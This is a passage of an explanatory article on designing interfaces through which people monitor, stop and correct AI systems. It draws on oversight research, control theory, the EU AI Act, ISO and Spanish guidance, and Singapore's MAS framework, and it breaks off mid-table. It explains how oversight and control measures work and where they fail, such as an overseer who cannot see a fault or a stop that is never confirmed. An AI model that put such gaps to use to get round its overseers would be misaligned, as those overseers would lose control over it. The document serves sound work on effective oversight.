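# Designing user interfaces for human oversight of AI: matching information and control to risk and autonomy

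## What an oversight interface is for

An oversight interface is the set of displays and controls that a person, the overseer, uses to monitor an AI system and intervene in what it does. The overseer's job is to keep the system's faults from causing harm. Overseers bring their own knowledge, but they learn about the running system mostly from the displays, and they can change only what the controls allow.

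*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for exercises in a university statistics course. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week, looking for answers that were wrong or that taught the material badly, and wrote feedback on them in the same interface. A tutor who knew statistics had a fair chance of noticing a bad answer but was much less able to act on it. The student had already read the answer, the tutor could not see who the student was, and the lecturer, who first wanted to establish how good the tutors' feedback was, used it to update the assistant only once.

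### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned the person to the role and trained them for it, so a user who happens to catch a mistake is not an overseer in this sense. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, but the definition does not depend on any one law. The paper's framework came out of a week-long seminar in 2025, which is described in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues).

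Oversight is a loop with four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene. Gaube and colleagues illustrate it with an AI tool that analyses CT scans of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability to them. A radiologist monitors the tool's output and notices that it has missed a bleed. The radiologist then judges what the miss could mean for the patient, decides to override the tool, and changes the report. The loop then starts again with monitoring the results of the intervention. Deciding to do nothing is also legitimate. The loop can involve other people as well, for example when the radiologist tells a safety officer or a developer about a pattern of errors that correcting a single report won't fix.

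Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer collects cues until they add up to a reason to act. First, the cues must be available. Useful cues include valid confidence estimates, violations of domain rules and outputs that depart from the expected distribution, but they lose their value when they arrive late or are scattered across several systems. The overseer must then detect them, which depends on how and for how long the interface presents them, and on the overseer's attention and training. Finally, the overseer must interpret them. A haemorrhage probability of 0.6 means little to someone who has never learned how often the tool is right at 0.6. Clear standards and feedback on how past cases turned out help with interpretation. A designer does well to identify which of these steps has failed before changing the interface, because adding data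 to the screen makes more cues available but can make the important one harder to detect.

In the framework, an overseer can intervene only if they are capable of it and the intervention is feasible. Capability covers authority, skill, willingness, coordination with other overseers, and situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For an intervention to be feasible, the action must exist, apply to the case and address the risk without taking too much time or effort. For example, a radiologist who can correct single reports but cannot suspend the tool can feasibly intervene for one patient, but not against a long run of similar errors.

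How much of this an interface must support depends on how much the organisation expects from oversight. The least demanding goal that Gaube and colleagues describe is handover, where a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the overseer has to pick out inadequate outputs while the system is still running. The most demanding goal is for the overseer to correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones unchanged, ideally so well that person and system together do better than either would alone.

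### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Oversight can fail even when someone has been assigned to do it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which risk is imminent and which action would avert it. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Fitting intentions means wanting to mitigate the risk while weighing the other interests involved appropriately.

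Their examples show how each condition can fail. A stop button that does not work gives a factory overseer only a "pseudo-option", a power that exists in appearance only. Watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, so the overseer lacks self-control even though the screen and button work. A racist overseer of university admissions may meet every other condition and use the override to do harm. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. An admissions committee may need only the power to disregard a recommendation, while a person overseeing a robot that works next to people may need a stop button.

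Sterz and colleagues list factors that help or hinder each condition. Five concern technical design: options to intervene, adaptability of the system, understandability, interpretable inputs and outputs, and preselection of the outputs to review. They connect these five only with causal power and epistemic access. They trace self-control and fitting intentions to individual and workplace factors, such as exhaustion, motivation, job design and conflicts between roles. The individual factors also include automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on AI outputs (Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). People are more likely to accept outputs without enough checking when a system performs well, because they then have good reason to spend their attention elsewhere.

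That division is probably a little too strict. For the last weeks of the statistics course, Faas and colleagues gave the tutors an interface with six modifications. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing with other tutors created a sense of community that they valued. Both plausibly affect attention and motivation, and therefore self-control. The tutors were still unsure whether their feedback mattered, which Faas and colleagues attribute to the missing link between the feedback and the assistant's behaviour. A better form could not have made the lecturer update the assistant more often. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from eight tutors on one course, but it fits the rest of the argument. An interface can supply information and control directly and make attention somewhat easier to sustain,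 but it cannot give overseers a power that the organisation has withheld.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for mitigating the risk. They warn against reading this as a claim about legal responsibility. On this account, an overseer whose controls do nothing is not morally responsible for the harm that follows, even if their job description says they are. So a designer who leaves out a control also affects whom it is fair to blame afterwards.

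### Observability and controllability

Epistemic access and causal power resemble two older and more exact concepts in control theory, observability and controllability. Control theory describes a system by its state (the quantities that determine how it will develop), its inputs (what someone can do to it) and its outputs (what someone can measure). If a system is observable, one can recover its state from measurements of its inputs and outputs, as Caltech's *Output Feedback* explains. If it is controllable, some sequence of inputs will take it from any state to any other in finite time.

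Both properties are simple to test in linear systems. In a system with state x, inputs u and outputs y, the new state at each step is Ax + Bu, and the display shows y = Cx. The matrix A describes how the state changes on its own, B describes how the controls change it, and C describes what the display shows of it.

Suppose an AI agent's state consists of two quantities, the number of files it has changed and the number of messages it has sent. Both stay the same until someone acts, so A is the identity matrix. The display reports only the number of files changed, so C is the row (1, 0). A system with n quantities is observable if the matrix with rows C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. Here C and CA are both (1, 0), so the rank is 1 and the system is not observable. Two runs that changed the same number of files would give the same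 readings, however long the overseer watched, even if the agent had sent no messages in one and five hundred in the other.

One fix is to display the messages, which adds the row (0, 1) and brings the rank to 2. The rank can also reach 2 without a new display if the messages affect the file count. Suppose a backup program saves every sent message again at each step, and each save counts as a file change. The file count then grows at each step by the number of messages, CA becomes (1, 1), and the overseer can work out the number of messages from two successive readings of the file count. A lecture in the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* works through a system with the same property, in which one output is enough to recover two quantities because the hidden one affects the visible one. Indirect evidence such as a log can therefore make up for a gap in the display, as long as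 what the overseer cannot see affects something they can see.

The corresponding test for controllability places the columns B, AB and so on side by side and checks whether the resulting matrix has rank n. If the only control restores files, B is the column with entries 1 and 0, AB is identical, and the rank is 1 instead of the required 2. No sequence of file restorations can recall a message. Adding messages to the display changes C but not B, so an interface can show an overseer a fault in full detail without providing any way to correct it.

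These tests do not carry over to present AI systems, because they require known matrices and linear behaviour. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) apply control theory to language and image models. Because these models are nonlinear and high-dimensional and have unknown dynamics, they rely on sampling. They try many inputs, measure a property of each output, such as its length or formality, sort the results into N bins, and estimate which bins a user can reach. The number of samples must be at least N and at least log(δ/N) / log(1 − p), where p is the smallest probability at which a bin counts as reachable and δ is the accepted chance of missing such a bin. With ten bins and 5% for both p and δ, 104 samples are enough. When they applied this method to prompting, they found that controllability was fragile and depended strongly on the experimental setting.

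The work gives a good reason not to assume that an instruction will have its intended effect. But the method has a drawback as a test of oversight, because it discards any outcome with a probability below p, and an overseer may be there precisely for an outcome that occurs once in ten thousand runs. It also does not address cases where a person must act before a deadline.

A designer can still ask the questions behind these tests about each fault that matters. Would the display look different if the fault were present, and early enough for the overseer to act? Could the overseer then use the available controls to bring the system to an acceptable state before the harm occurs? For an oversight interface, observability is how far the overseer can learn the system's relevant state from what the interface shows, and controllability is how far the overseer can move the system from its present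 state to an acceptable one in the time available. Limiting observability to the relevant state makes it much easier to achieve, since an overseer can see that a message has left the company without knowing the value of every parameter in the model. The time limit makes controllability harder to achieve, because the textbook definition allows any finite time.

*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes predictability and directability, along with observability, as crucial in autonomous agents. Predictability is how well the overseer can tell what the system will do next. Directability is how well the overseer can steer the system while it works, by changing its goals, limits or priorities. A stop button alone only lets the overseer end the work. In the example above, a list of the agent's planned actions would add predictability, and a setting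 that bars messages to outsiders would add directability. Both properties are most valuable when nobody can undo the agent's action.

None of these properties guarantees that a person is monitoring the system. Saghafian and colleagues examined twelve articles on automated systems and found that researchers use "oversight" in much the same sense as "transparency". They argue that oversight has to go further and let a person take control and bring the system back to a safe state. They also describe what the literature calls the automation conundrum, in which people watch automation less closely as it becomes more reliable, so their situation awareness declines and they are less able to step in when it fails.

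### In the loop and on the loop

People often use "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely to describe an overseer's position. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by the person's causal role. A human in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, meaning that the process produces its output by default and the person can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. For example, an agent that waits for consent before it sends a message has a human in the loop, while a fleet of warehouse robots that navigates by itself as an operator watches metrics and camera feeds has a human on the loop.

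On a well-known ten-level scale of automation, approval and veto can be adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux point out that this small step changes the kind of role the person has. It also changes what happens when the person is distracted. A system that needs approval waits, and the likely danger is that the person clicks hurriedly to get it moving again, whereas a system that only allows a veto proceeds, and the fault goes through unseen.

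Baum and Laux conclude that oversight is a form of being on the loop, and that routinely approving every output is not oversight. By contrast, in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg counts human approval of outputs among the kinds of involvement that serve the aims of oversight, although she regards the AI Act's concept as narrower. This disagreement matters less for design than it may seem. Baum and Laux accept that one person can both approve outputs and oversee the system, though with a risk of bias and conflicting duties. An approval prompt can serve oversight if the person responding has the information to judge the request and a real possibility of refusing it.

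They add that the person's judgment must be at least partly independent of the system. Their example is a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system in intensive care for so long that they have adopted its criteria for which patients are in danger. The clinician can still override an alert, but now judges the system by standards learned from it. An interface that shows only the system's risk score, without the measurements behind it, would presumably make this worse.

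Oversight on the loop can also differ in timing. The warehouse operator works synchronously and can stop a robot before it does damage. The statistics tutors worked asynchronously, reading conversations that were already over, so their feedback could at best improve later answers. Oversight is synchronous if the reviewer can change a decision before it takes effect, so Baum and Laux include cases where an organisation holds decisions back until someone has reviewed the day's batch. Oversight can also be anticipatory, with a person setting limits before the system runs and revising them after seeing how it behaves. One autonomous car can involve all of these positions except the tutors'. It may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes, choose its route by default while the driver can overrule it, and brake in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A live display comes too late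 to help with the braking, so the only useful control is a setting that someone adjusts beforehand, such as the distance at which the brakes engage.

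## What laws and standards require of the interface

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed "with appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). These include systems that identify people at a distance from their faces and systems that help decide who receives public benefits. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, so an overseer may need to see how people are using the system as well as what it produces.

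Companies do not have to comply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include both examples above. The date is 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices.

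### From abilities to displays and controls

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that overseers must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". It mentions a stop button as one way to halt the system but otherwise leaves the choice of displays and controls to the designer. The table shows one way to provide these abilities in a system that proposes how much aid a public authority should pay a family. The example comes from a non-binding guideline on human oversight by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, but most of the displays and controls are only illustrations.

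| What the overseer must be able to do | What the display could show | What the controls could allow |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults | Types of household for which its predictions are weak; a warning when proposals leave their usual range | Opening the cases behind a warning |
| (b) Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | The family's income and circumstances next to the proposed amount | Practising on cases with planted errors |
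| (c) Interpret its output correctly | The reasons for the amount, and how accurate the system has been in similar cases | Changing one fact, such as income, to see how the amount changes |
| (d) Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether the amount is still a proposal, an approved award or a completed payment | Assessing the case without the system, entering another amount, recalling a payment |
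| (e) Intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state | Which cases it is working on, and whether it has really stopped | Pausing new proposals while officials continue by hand |

Monitoring and interpretation, abilities (a) and (c), depend on observability. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), sets two conditions for control over an AI system. The system must represent its state to a controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. ISO calls the two together "controllability", so the term includes what control theory calls observability. The controller can be a human or another external agent, so a system could meet both conditions without any human overseer. ISO therefore describes controllability as a technical prerequisite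 of human oversight.

According to the specification, a controller can observe a system's state by requesting values, receiving signals that the system sends, or watching its physical behaviour. An oversight interface could provide for these with a panel that the overseer consults, an alert, and a camera feed, respectively. ISO also warns that nobody can fully determine a deep-learning model's possible outputs in advance, so states that the designers never identified can always exist. It counts every uncertain state as unsafe. A status light that stays green after the system stops sending data would therefore be a mistake, because the overseer no longer knows the system's state.

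To help people interpret results, AESIA recommends explanations that move from the general to the particular, language suited to the reader, and counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result. In the aid example, officials see in plain language whether the proposals follow the authority's policies, how well the system predicts hardship and whether similar families receive similar proposals. Technicians see the same information in technical terms. Families learn why they received a certain amount, or what would have led the authority to accept a rejected application. The guideline contains little about how to arrange this information or how much of it a person can use at once.

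Awareness of automation bias, ability (b), is harder to translate into an interface feature because it concerns the overseer's own thinking. People could easily stop reading a permanent on-screen notice about it. AESIA proposes training and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In its smart insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose. AESIA restricts the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. However, people who know they are in a test may check more carefully than they do at work.

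Ability (d) combines several actions that need different controls. An official can disregard a proposal by giving it no weight, override it by replacing it with another amount, or reverse it after it has taken effect. The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a separate clause for each of these functions and another for the transition to a safe state. The German standards institute, DIN, lists the draft in its catalogue as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN published the English version on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry runs until 7 October 2026, so the text may still change.

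Reversal is the least dependable of these actions. ISO notes that some changes to a system's surroundings cannot be undone, and advises particular care in fields such as manufacturing. Many office tasks also have effects that cannot be undone. An authority can recalculate an award, for example, but it cannot undo the month a family spent without money. If an undo button restores only the database record, the interface should make that clear before the overseer relies on it.

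### Stopping in a safe state

Stopping a system does not always make the situation safe. ISO defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A patient who depends on an insulin pump may be harmed if the pump just switches off. AESIA requires every system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for restoring the process the system supported. The pump's stop control might therefore need to start a manual dosing procedure or notify a doctor as well as halt the software.

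The interface must also show whether the stop worked. According to ISO, a system that fails to reach the intended state may return to its original state, try again or stay where it was. The specification also defines an "out of control" state, in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for instance because communication has broken down. A button that changes colour when pressed shows only that the overseer pressed it. The overseer needs confirmation from the system itself, and another way to stop it if no confirmation arrives.

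Whether a system counts as safe depends on whose interests the designer includes. ISO gives the example of a credit system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will not repay. ISO treats this as a failure to work as specified, but not necessarily as an unsafe state. A designer who applies the same judgment under the AI Act could miss a harm, because Article 14 is also meant to protect fundamental rights and a wrongful refusal may be discriminatory. The designer has to decide which consequences for applicants are unwanted before deciding when to warn the overseer.

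Sometimes a person has to take over the work as well as stop the system. ISO describes this in terms of control points, the parts of an interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch or a software function. In a transfer of control, the new controller engages a set of these points and the previous one releases them. Taking over is therefore separate from using the controls, just as a driver can hold a steering wheel without turning it. An engagement can include a confirmation, which helps prevent a period when the system and the person each assume the other is in charge.

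### Two reviewers for biometric identification

The most specific rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, in which a system compares biometric data, such as a face in camera footage, with a database. In practice, paragraph 5 requires an approval gate, because the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

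The word "separately" matters for the interface because a second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match judges less independently. Until both reviewers have finished, the interface could hide each one's decision from the other and withhold the identification from everyone else. The draft standard appears to address both points, since DIN's contents list for it includes the technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs, requirements for the review interface and mechanisms for keeping reviewers independent.

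The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A provider with customers in several countries may therefore need to let each customer set the number of reviewers and limit who can change that setting.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires police to request authorisation when they use an AI system to search recorded material for a specific suspect or convicted person. They must apply to a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, either before the search or within 48 hours at the latest. The initial identification of a possible suspect from objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence is exempt. If the authority refuses, the police must immediately stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. An interface that links each search to its authorisation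 could do both at once, so nobody would have to find every copy of the data by hand.

### What the provider builds and what the deployer runs

The AI Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 13, on transparency, covers the information the provider supplies about the system, including its capabilities and limitations. Deployers also use that information for the data protection impact assessments that other EU laws require.

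Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

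Under these duties, a hospital that finds a pattern of errors in its scan-reading tool has to suspend the tool, so someone there needs both a control to suspend it and permission to use that control. The provider can build the control, but only the hospital can authorise a radiologist to use it. An overseer without both lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, so the arrangement may differ between hospitals.

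AESIA assigns the tasks in more detail. The provider supplies the interface, the forced-error mode and the mechanisms for each level of autonomy. The deployer chooses the level that suits its use and trains people to work with the interface. This division is reasonable, but the deployer can choose only among the levels the provider has built. An authority cannot have officials approve large payments and only monitor small ones if the product has a single setting for all payments.

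The guideline also lists the documents a provider should prepare for the interface, with separate manuals on risk management, data, technical documentation, records, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This order follows the articles of the Act and should help an inspector. But an official with a doubtful proposal on the screen would find instructions for that situation more useful, and these might draw on five of the eight manuals.

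Deployers must keep the logs that the system generates, as far as they control them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. A companion draft standard, prEN 18229-1, covers what those logs should contain and was submitted for enquiry in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, are preparing these standards at the European Commission's request. The draft covers events that help to analyse hazardous situations and events that support the deployer's monitoring. For biometric systems, it also covers the input data, the reference database and the people who took part in the review.

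AESIA recommends logging both what the system proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. A supervisor can then find out how often officials change the system's proposals, and in which kinds of case. A record of the final decision alone would not show whether an official had disagreed with the system.

### How much oversight is enough

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but gives no scale for these factors and no rule for combining them. Article 14 also does not specify how quickly an alert must appear, how many cases one person may oversee or how long a stop may take. Its only number is the minimum of two reviewers for biometric identification. The law covers both insulin pumps and benefit claims, so it could hardly set one response time for all systems. But this lack of detail means two competent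 designers could reach quite different conclusions about the same product.

The Spanish guideline does little to settle the matter. AESIA reads paragraph 3 mainly as dividing responsibility between provider and deployer. Elsewhere it says that a person should usually validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It does not particularly recommend human-on-the-loop arrangements, which it defines as intervention after the system has acted, because harm to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse.

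This default has two problems. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so a rule that recommends approval for high-risk systems gives nearly the same answer for all of them, however much their risks differ. AESIA itself says that there are often too many actions for a person to intervene in each. The advice is most convincing for its two examples. A doctor can check a proposed dose before the patient takes it, and an official can examine aid applications one by one because none needs an immediate answer. It is much less convincing for a system that acts many times a second. Baum and Laux would not count approving every output as oversight at all, whereas AESIA treats it as the strongest form.

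The draft standard seems more flexible. According to DIN's contents list, it begins with identifying risk scenarios and then covers the "reaction timeframe", the selection of measures, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and overload. It sorts the measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The order of the clauses suggests that the time available to react will help determine the kind of oversight, which would be more useful to a designer than a general preference for approval. Other clauses cover when measures can be left to the deployer and limits on residual risk, the risk that remains after other precautions.

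The committee has changed its plans before. In December 2025, AESIA still expected a single draft to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, but logging and oversight now have separate drafts. Any threshold in the oversight draft could still change, but designers can already use its clause headings as a list of questions, such as how long the overseer has to react and what happens when too many alerts arrive together.

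Singapore has also taken a proportionate approach, but for a single industry. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk. According to Digital Policy Alert, they apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, including agents. Institutions should apply controls such as human oversight, testing and monitoring in proportion to risk, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. They should meet part of the guidelines from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028.

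The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that, under the guidelines, a risk assessment should consider how much autonomy the institution has given the system and what could happen if it performs badly. Basic policies are enough for drafting emails or summarising internal meeting notes, while decisions on credit and insurance need stricter controls. These examples give a bank somewhat more guidance than the word "commensurate" alone. The AI Act is more specific about what the overseer must be able to do, including interpreting an output and stopping the system.

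*Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a separate paper from July 2026, comes closer to interface design. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS wrote it with banks and technology firms for AI agents that act on their own, for example by making payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. Its premise is that such agents work too fast for practical human oversight, so it places checkpoints before their actions. According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), a checkpoint verifies that a proposed action stays within the agent's mandate and risk limits, and records it before the agent carries it out. Firms have tried the framework in areas such as payments, wealth management and compliance reviews.

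According to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, the framework also defines how an action triggers human oversight. A bank employee could set the limits beforehand and examine only the payments that the checkpoint flags, instead of following every payment. The employee would then depend on the checkpoint to flag the right payments, and would need some way to learn which ones it had let through. SAFR also has less legal force than the AI Act. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

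Banks may prefer this arrangement to approving every action partly because of cost. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of one banking customer-service agent's variable running costs, compared with 20 to 25% for the tokens the model processed. He suggests reserving human judgment for cases such as suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new recipients, chosen by customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. MongoDB sells software to this market and the figures come from a single workflow, so they are weak evidence of costs elsewhere. MAS has not yet settled its expectations for agents in particular, and plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful.

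## Deriving interface requirements from risk, autonomy and context

To work out what proportionate oversight means for a particular screen, a designer can list the harmful actions the system could take, rate each one, and decide what the system may do alone. The displays and controls then follow from what an overseer would have to see and do.

### From a list of harms to a screen

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads complaints, checks orders, pays customers back and writes to them. The designer first lists specific harmful actions the agent could take, such as paying 5,000 euros into the wrong account. Specific actions are more useful to list than general faults such as "inaccuracy", because an overseer can block them. The list should also include failures to act, such as refusing a valid claim.

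The designer then rates each action for severity, probability, reversibility and time to harm, which is the time from the first visible sign of a fault to the resulting harm. Overpaying a customer by 40 euros is fairly likely but mild. Paying 5,000 euros into the wrong account is rarer and more serious, and the shop may have little time to recover the money. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, nobody can take the message back, so an overseer would have to see the draft before it is sent. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, recommend specifying how detectable each failure is, along with its speed and severity. A wrongful refusal is hard to detect because it can look like a justified one until the customer complains.

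Next, the designer decides how much autonomy the agent has for each action. For example, the agent could pay small refunds by itself, wait for approval before paying large ones, and have no access to the function that closes accounts.

Finally, the designer works out what the overseer must see to recognise each harmful action and what they must do to prevent or repair it. For a payment to the wrong account, the interface has to show that the account differs from the one the customer paid from and provide a control to hold the payment. If no display and control could work before the harm occurs, the designer has to add an automatic limit, reduce the agent's autonomy or leave the function out. Manheim and Homewood stress that meaningful supervision is not always possible, and they want developers to argue, for each risk, that the chosen methods are enough.

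The results hold only for one context of use, so the designer has to repeat the procedure when the use changes. In an example from Manheim and Homewood, oversight of a self-driving car depends on someone inside being able to take over if rain blinds the sensors. That doesn't work if the passengers are children. If the car is making a delivery with nobody inside, it may pull over to wait for instructions without anyone noticing. The software is the same, but someone outside the car now needs an alert and a control that were unnecessary when a passenger could take over.

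### Scales of autonomy

Researchers have proposed several scales of what a system may do alone. The ten-level scale, which puts human approval and human veto at adjacent levels, goes back to one that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978 for the remote control of undersea equipment. At the lower levels the computer offers a person options, and at the top it decides and acts without human involvement. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected.

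One number hides a good deal, because a system can do some parts of a task alone and leave others to a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divide the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation:

1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
3. choosing an action
4. carrying it out

The refund agent might collect the documents and estimate the likelihood of fraud automatically, leave the decision to an employee, and then make the payment automatically. The stages help a designer find gaps in the display. If the agent filters the documents at the first stage, the employee who decides at the third sees only the documents it kept, and may need a way to open the rest.

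*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the work, and the agent helps on request. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the work, can edit the agent's output and can take over at any time. At level 3, the agent leads and the user is a consultant who can pause it, comment and request changes, but may have no way to take direct control. At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent. At level 5, the user is an observer who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

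Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator may run unattended all day. They consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 to work with many lower-stakes decisions. They concede that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, though it may still be justified in a closed test environment or where human intervention would demonstrably make the result worse.

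Risk management already uses these levels, though sometimes with changes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts them but describes the level 5 user as able only to monitor. A designer following that description could leave out the off-switch, which is the only control Feng and colleagues provide at that level. The role names can also mislead, because an older scale by Morris and colleagues, included in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), gives the roles to the AI. Its level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and its level 3 is "AI as a collaborator", whereas the user on the newer scale is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A specification should therefore state what the system may do as well as its level.

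An agent's autonomy level is harder to measure than to assign. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails to reach a chosen success rate, the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and so on. The agent's level depends on the least human involvement it needs to succeed. This seems to conflict with their own definition, because an agent that can complete every task alone would count as level 5 even if its developer had set it to ask before each payment. The agent's actual permissions are probably a better guide for interface design.

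### How people perform when automation fails

A higher level of automation has a drawback that appears only when something goes wrong. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, in tasks such as process control and aviation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from less to more automation and calculated how closely that order matched the ranking of people's performance. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

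When the automation worked, performance improved as the degree of automation rose (average tau of 0.51 over 16 experiments). When it failed and people had to do the task themselves, those who had used a higher degree of automation did worse (average tau of −0.34 over nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to fall as the degree of automation rose, but less consistently. Five of the eleven experiments that measured it pointed to a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

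The trade-off was much steeper where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the averages were 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for breakdowns. Onnasch and colleagues found no level below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if it matters that they can take over. For the refund agent, this favours a screen where the employee uses the evidence to choose the amount over one that presents a finished decision, at least for cases that employees would have to handle during a breakdown.

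Not all six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 rests on very little data. Rankings give the direction of an effect but not its size, and most of the experiments used students as participants. The breakdowns were also complete, whereas a refund agent is more likely to keep working and get an occasional case wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning object more fundamentally that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and behave in ways that nobody can predict from such data, so designers should build up principles from observation instead. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off model against similar criticism from Kaber and argues that simplifying or elaborating it would meet some of the concerns. The direction of the effect is plausible enough to guide a first design, but a designer could not use the numbers to predict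 how employees will perform with a particular screen.

### Required information and controls

The table combines risk with autonomy. It draws together the ideas above and is not a tested standard. Each row describes the risk of a single action, so one agent can fall into several cells.

| Risk of the action | System proposes, person acts | System acts after consent | System acts unless a person stops it | System acts alone within limits |
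|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low:** small loss, easy to repair | **Show** the proposal and its main reason. **Control:** edit or ignore it. | **Show** similar requests together. **Control:** approve or refuse them as a group, or stop requiring consent. | **Show** pending and recent actions. **Control:** cancel or undo. | **Show** totals, error rates and a random sample. **Control:** undo, pause, change the limits. |
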